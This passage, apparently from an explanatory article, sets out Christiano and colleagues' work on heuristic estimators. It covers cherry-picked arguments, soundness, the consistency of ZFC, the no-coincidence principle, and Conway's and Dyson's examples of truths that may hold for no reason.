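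where s is between ½ and 1 and each f(x) is +1 or −1 with no apparent pattern. If the signs are random, the series has a finite total with probability 1. For s = ⅔, the total has a standard deviation of about 1.9. But the positive terms on their own add up to infinity, and the negative terms to minus infinity. Proving the first 150,000 or so positive terms raises the estimate to about 100. Proving the first 1.2 million negative terms then lowers it to about −100, and further positive terms can raise it again. Neither side ever runs out of terms.

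A debate, in which two sides take turns to give their best remaining argument, doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose f(x) is 2 for a third of the terms and −1 for the rest, so its average is still 0. Each argument for a high total contributes a 2, while each argument for a low total contributes a −1. The 2s are rarer, so the debater who needs them has to go further along the series, where the terms are smaller, but this only partly offsets the advantage. For s = ⅔, the estimate is about 5.5 after 1,000 arguments from each side and about 59 after a million from each. The estimate grows without limit, although the true total is finite and has a standard deviation of about 2.7.

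Provable bounds on the quantity don't help. In the earlier example with signs of +1 and −1 and s = ⅔, suppose the quantity is the total of the series, replaced by −1 if it is below −1 and by 1 if it is above 1. Once the proved terms add up to −100, the remaining terms have less than a 1% chance of making up the difference, so the estimate is close to −1. More proofs can bring the total of the proved terms to 100, which moves the estimate close to 1. The estimate can keep moving back and forth like this forever, whatever the true value is.

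### Who should allow for the selection?

An estimator that uses only the set of arguments Π can't reliably detect and correct for how they were selected. In the million-term example, the arguer gives proofs that 500,000 terms are positive. Someone who knew that these were all the positive terms could infer that the rest are −1 and calculate the exact total. But an arguer who had found only some of the positive terms could have given the same proofs. The right correction would then be different, even though Π would be identical.

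Christiano and colleagues conclude that anyone who relies on an estimate from untrusted arguments also needs a view about how the arguer chose them. For example, if the arguer wanted the highest possible estimate, the absence of a stronger argument is itself evidence. They consider the estimate a reasonable belief only when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments.

The other reply is to score arguments by quality and search for good ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest, as a rough starting point, scoring an argument π for a statement φ by

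log G(φ | π) − length of π

Here the logarithm is to base 2 and the length is in bits. A circuit with 20 input bits might output 1 on all 1,048,576 possible inputs. If we treat the outputs as coin tosses, the score with no argument is −1,048,576. Checking every input raises the probability to 1 but takes more than a million steps, so even at one bit per step the score is no better. A 1,000-bit proof would score −1,000.

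The same formula penalises the selective proofs. The false claim that the million-term sum is above 100,000 has a default probability of about 2^(−7,200), which gives a score of about −7,200. Proving all the positive terms raises the probability almost to 1, but just specifying which terms those are takes about a million bits, so the score falls to about −1,000,000.

Scoring is the more promising reply because it doesn't require assumptions about the arguer's motives. But length is a crude measure of how surprising an argument is, and Christiano and colleagues don't think penalizing length fully solves the problem. Finding the good arguments may also be hard.

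So far, the estimates that never settle all involve badly behaved quantities, such as series whose positive and negative parts are both infinite. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some condition on the quantity would guarantee that its estimate settles, but they don't know how to define one. They say that if a subtler kind of cherry-picking worked on every quantity, it would cast doubt on the whole project.

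### Soundness

The opposite problem is that there may be no argument to find. Suppose that, beyond some point, p + 2 were composite for every prime p that anyone checked. This evidence would eventually outweigh the heuristic argument that there are infinitely many twin primes. But it would still be unclear whether there must be an overlooked reason or whether twin primes could stop by coincidence.

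Christiano and colleagues define the question in terms of an opponent and a defender of a statement φ. The opponent submits a set of arguments Π, and the defender then adds more to make a larger set Π′. The statement is heuristically plausible if there is some fixed positive probability that the defender can always exceed:

inf over Π of [ sup over Π′ containing Π of G(φ | Π′) ] > 0

The infimum (inf) is the lowest estimate the opponent can force, and the supremum (sup) is the highest estimate the defender can then reach. An estimator is sound if every true statement is plausible.

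For example, a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions in positive integers, but counting cubes gives a probability of 0 that this is true. A defender can raise the estimate again by citing the identity that generates large solutions from small ones.

Even requiring only a positive probability is demanding, because many statements about all whole numbers start with a probability of 0. If a property holds for each number with an independent probability of 99.9%, the probability that it holds for every number is 0. Whenever such a statement is true, a sound estimator needs an argument that exceptions become rare fast enough. Proving that an interesting estimator is sound would therefore require proving that no such statement is ever true by coincidence. Christiano and colleagues expect this to be difficult or impossible.

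### Trivial soundness and a stricter threshold

Some estimators are sound for uninteresting reasons:

- An estimator might never give a statement a probability of 0 unless someone disproves it. Logical inductors behave this way.
- It might defer to the longest argument, so that the defender always wins by going last.
- It might accept inductive evidence, and give a statement a probability of 50% after 10^100 successful cases.
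- It might always reserve some probability for a reason that nobody has found.

None of these rules shows that a reason exists. Soundness is therefore interesting only for deductive estimators that also have other desirable properties.

A stricter version sets a minimum probability for each true statement. Write every sentence in binary, using a code in which no sentence is the beginning of another. The sum of 2^(−length) over all sentences is then at most 1. An estimator is ε-sound if the value of the inf–sup expression for every true sentence is greater than

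ε × 2^(−length)

For a sentence of 100 bits and ε = 1/1,000, the threshold is about 8 × 10^(−34). If the estimates are well calibrated, the expected number of true sentences at or below their thresholds is at most the sum of all the thresholds, which is at most ε. Violations should therefore be unlikely when ε is small.

The threshold can't be much higher for long sentences. Some real numbers have binary digits that no algorithm can guess better than chance. For such a number, exactly one of the 2^k possible statements specifying its first k digits is true, and we can't expect any estimator to give that statement a probability much above 2^(−k).

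### A sentence about its own estimate

A stronger requirement would be that, for every true statement, there are arguments that bring the estimate as close to 1 as we like and keep it there whatever other arguments anyone adds.

A self-referential sentence rules this out. Let D be the sentence "No arguments can bring the estimate of this sentence permanently close to 1." If some arguments could, D would be false, and its true negation would have an estimate stuck near 0. If none could, D would be true, and the estimator would never become fully confident of it. In both cases, there is a truth of which the estimator is not fully confident. (Christiano and colleagues use a sentence about whether arguments can always bring the estimate back to 1, and their proof needs the extra assumption that the estimate doesn't swing forever.)

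This doesn't conflict with soundness, which requires only that a true statement keep a nonzero probability. D can be true while its estimate is 99%, and the other 1% covers the possibility that the estimator is unsound.

One could attack soundness directly with the sentence "This sentence is heuristically implausible." If the sentence is true, the estimator is unsound. But the sentence can also be false and plausible, which soundness allows. Christiano and colleagues expect the estimate for it to rise and fall forever as the two sides add arguments. They know of no self-referential sentence that makes soundness impossible.

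### The consistency of set theory

The best candidate they know for a true but implausible statement is the consistency of a strong axiom system, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is consistent if no proof from its axioms leads to a contradiction. Gödel showed that, if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. The default heuristic estimate is that ZFC is almost certainly inconsistent, because it treats each of the infinitely many possible proofs as having some independent chance of reaching a contradiction.

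Christiano and colleagues describe two ways a defender might respond:

- **Build a model.** Start with the empty set and repeatedly add all the sets that can be formed from those already there. If this continues long enough to reach an "inaccessible cardinal", a size too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations, the resulting collection satisfies every axiom of ZFC. ZFC can describe the construction but can't prove that it goes that far. Christiano and colleagues have no idea whether an inaccessible cardinal is heuristically plausible.
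- **Count the existence of an argument as evidence.** ZFC proves that, for every finite set of its axioms, it contains a proof that those axioms are consistent. An estimator that found the mere existence of an argument persuasive could therefore be almost sure that each finite set is consistent. There are only countably many such sets, so it could be almost sure about all of them at once. Any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so ZFC would be consistent too.

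A proof system can't use the second method because, by Löb's theorem, it can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. The theorem doesn't seem to apply to an estimator, because its reliance on an unseen argument remains open to revision. But without an actual estimator, nobody can tell whether either response would work.

### The no-coincidence principle

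The belief behind soundness is the no-coincidence principle, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023) describes in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* as the view that if "an apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Gowers argues that when mathematicians call an unproved statement probably true, they are judging whether a reason for it to be false is likely to exist.

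For example, mathematicians believe that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits occurs as often as it would in random digits. Nobody has even proved that the digits don't eventually consist only of 0s and 1s. But the first 62.8 trillion digits show no bias, and Gowers finds it very hard to imagine a reason for a bias that starts later.

Some striking coincidences turn out to have reasons. The number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, which is within a trillionth of an integer. According to Gowers, number theorists can write it as a series that begins 640,320³ + 744 and has only tiny terms after that.

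Christiano and colleagues think mathematicians have found at least a heuristic explanation for a significant majority of well-studied numerical regularities, including Chebyshev's bias. They argue that an inexplicable regularity would attract attention, so people would probably remember any counterexamples. They base this on their impression of mathematical practice and haven't made a systematic count.

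The principle needs a restriction, because anyone can construct a statement that looks like a coincidence. The sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, √103 and √104 are 5, 4, 1 and 9. Presuming independence gives this a probability of one in 10,000, but it needs no explanation, since the statement just lists the digits. Gowers therefore applies the principle only to "natural" statements. In a discussion of ARC's version, Jacob Hilton hopes to use a statement's complexity instead of mathematical taste. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 statements, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten should be true for no particular reason. The threshold of ε × 2^(−length) shrinks with length for the same reason.

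What counts as a reason also matters. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) describes a hypothetical thousand-digit counterexample to the Goldbach conjecture. Trying every possible pair of primes would prove the number is a counterexample, but would hardly be a good reason. The paper's "weak no-coincidence principle" requires a reasonably efficient proof.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a precise conjecture of this kind about circuits, though ARC has not worked on it directly for a while. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) suggests wide neural networks as another setting for it.

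### Truths that may hold for no reason

In *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems* (2013), the mathematician John Conway argued that some simple statements are true but have no proof. His example is about whether a sequence that starts at 8 ever returns to 8. Each even number is multiplied by 3/2, and each odd number is multiplied by 3/4 and rounded to the nearest integer, so the sequence runs 8, 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and so on.

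Each number has exactly one predecessor, so the rule also works backwards. In both directions, numbers roughly double every twelve steps on average. Conway followed the sequence both ways until it passed 10^400. He called it "probvious", short for "probabilistically obvious", that the sequence never returns to its starting number. But there is a tiny chance that the forward and backward sequences meet at some enormous number, and Conway saw nothing in the rule that a proof could use to exclude this.

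The physicist Freeman Dyson gave another example on the website Edge: reversing the digits of a power of 2 never gives a power of 5. If the digits behave randomly, the chance of a match falls about tenfold with each extra digit.

A tiny chance of failure doesn't show that a proof is impossible. The corrected heuristic for a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ left a 2.2% chance of a solution, yet there is a proof that none exists. Conway's claim depends on the rule having no hidden structure, which is hard to prove. Conway acknowledged this, and expected that it would also be impossible to prove that the question can't be settled.

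Even if Conway and Dyson are right, their examples don't contradict soundness. A heuristic argument already gives these statements probabilities close to 1, so they are not coincidences. Christiano and colleagues share Conway's view that unprovable truths are probably common, and they give a similar example. Let f(n) be 0 or 1 with no structure. The claim that more than 1% of the first N values are 1s, for every N above 100, has about a 4 × 10^(−29) chance of failing, but a proof would need some structure in f.

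If Conway's sequence did return to 8, that would be an outrageous coincidence, but a finite calculation could confirm it and raise the estimate to 1. A counterexample to soundness would have to be a statement that is true despite overwhelming odds against it, that no finite calculation can confirm, and that no argument ever makes seem more likely.
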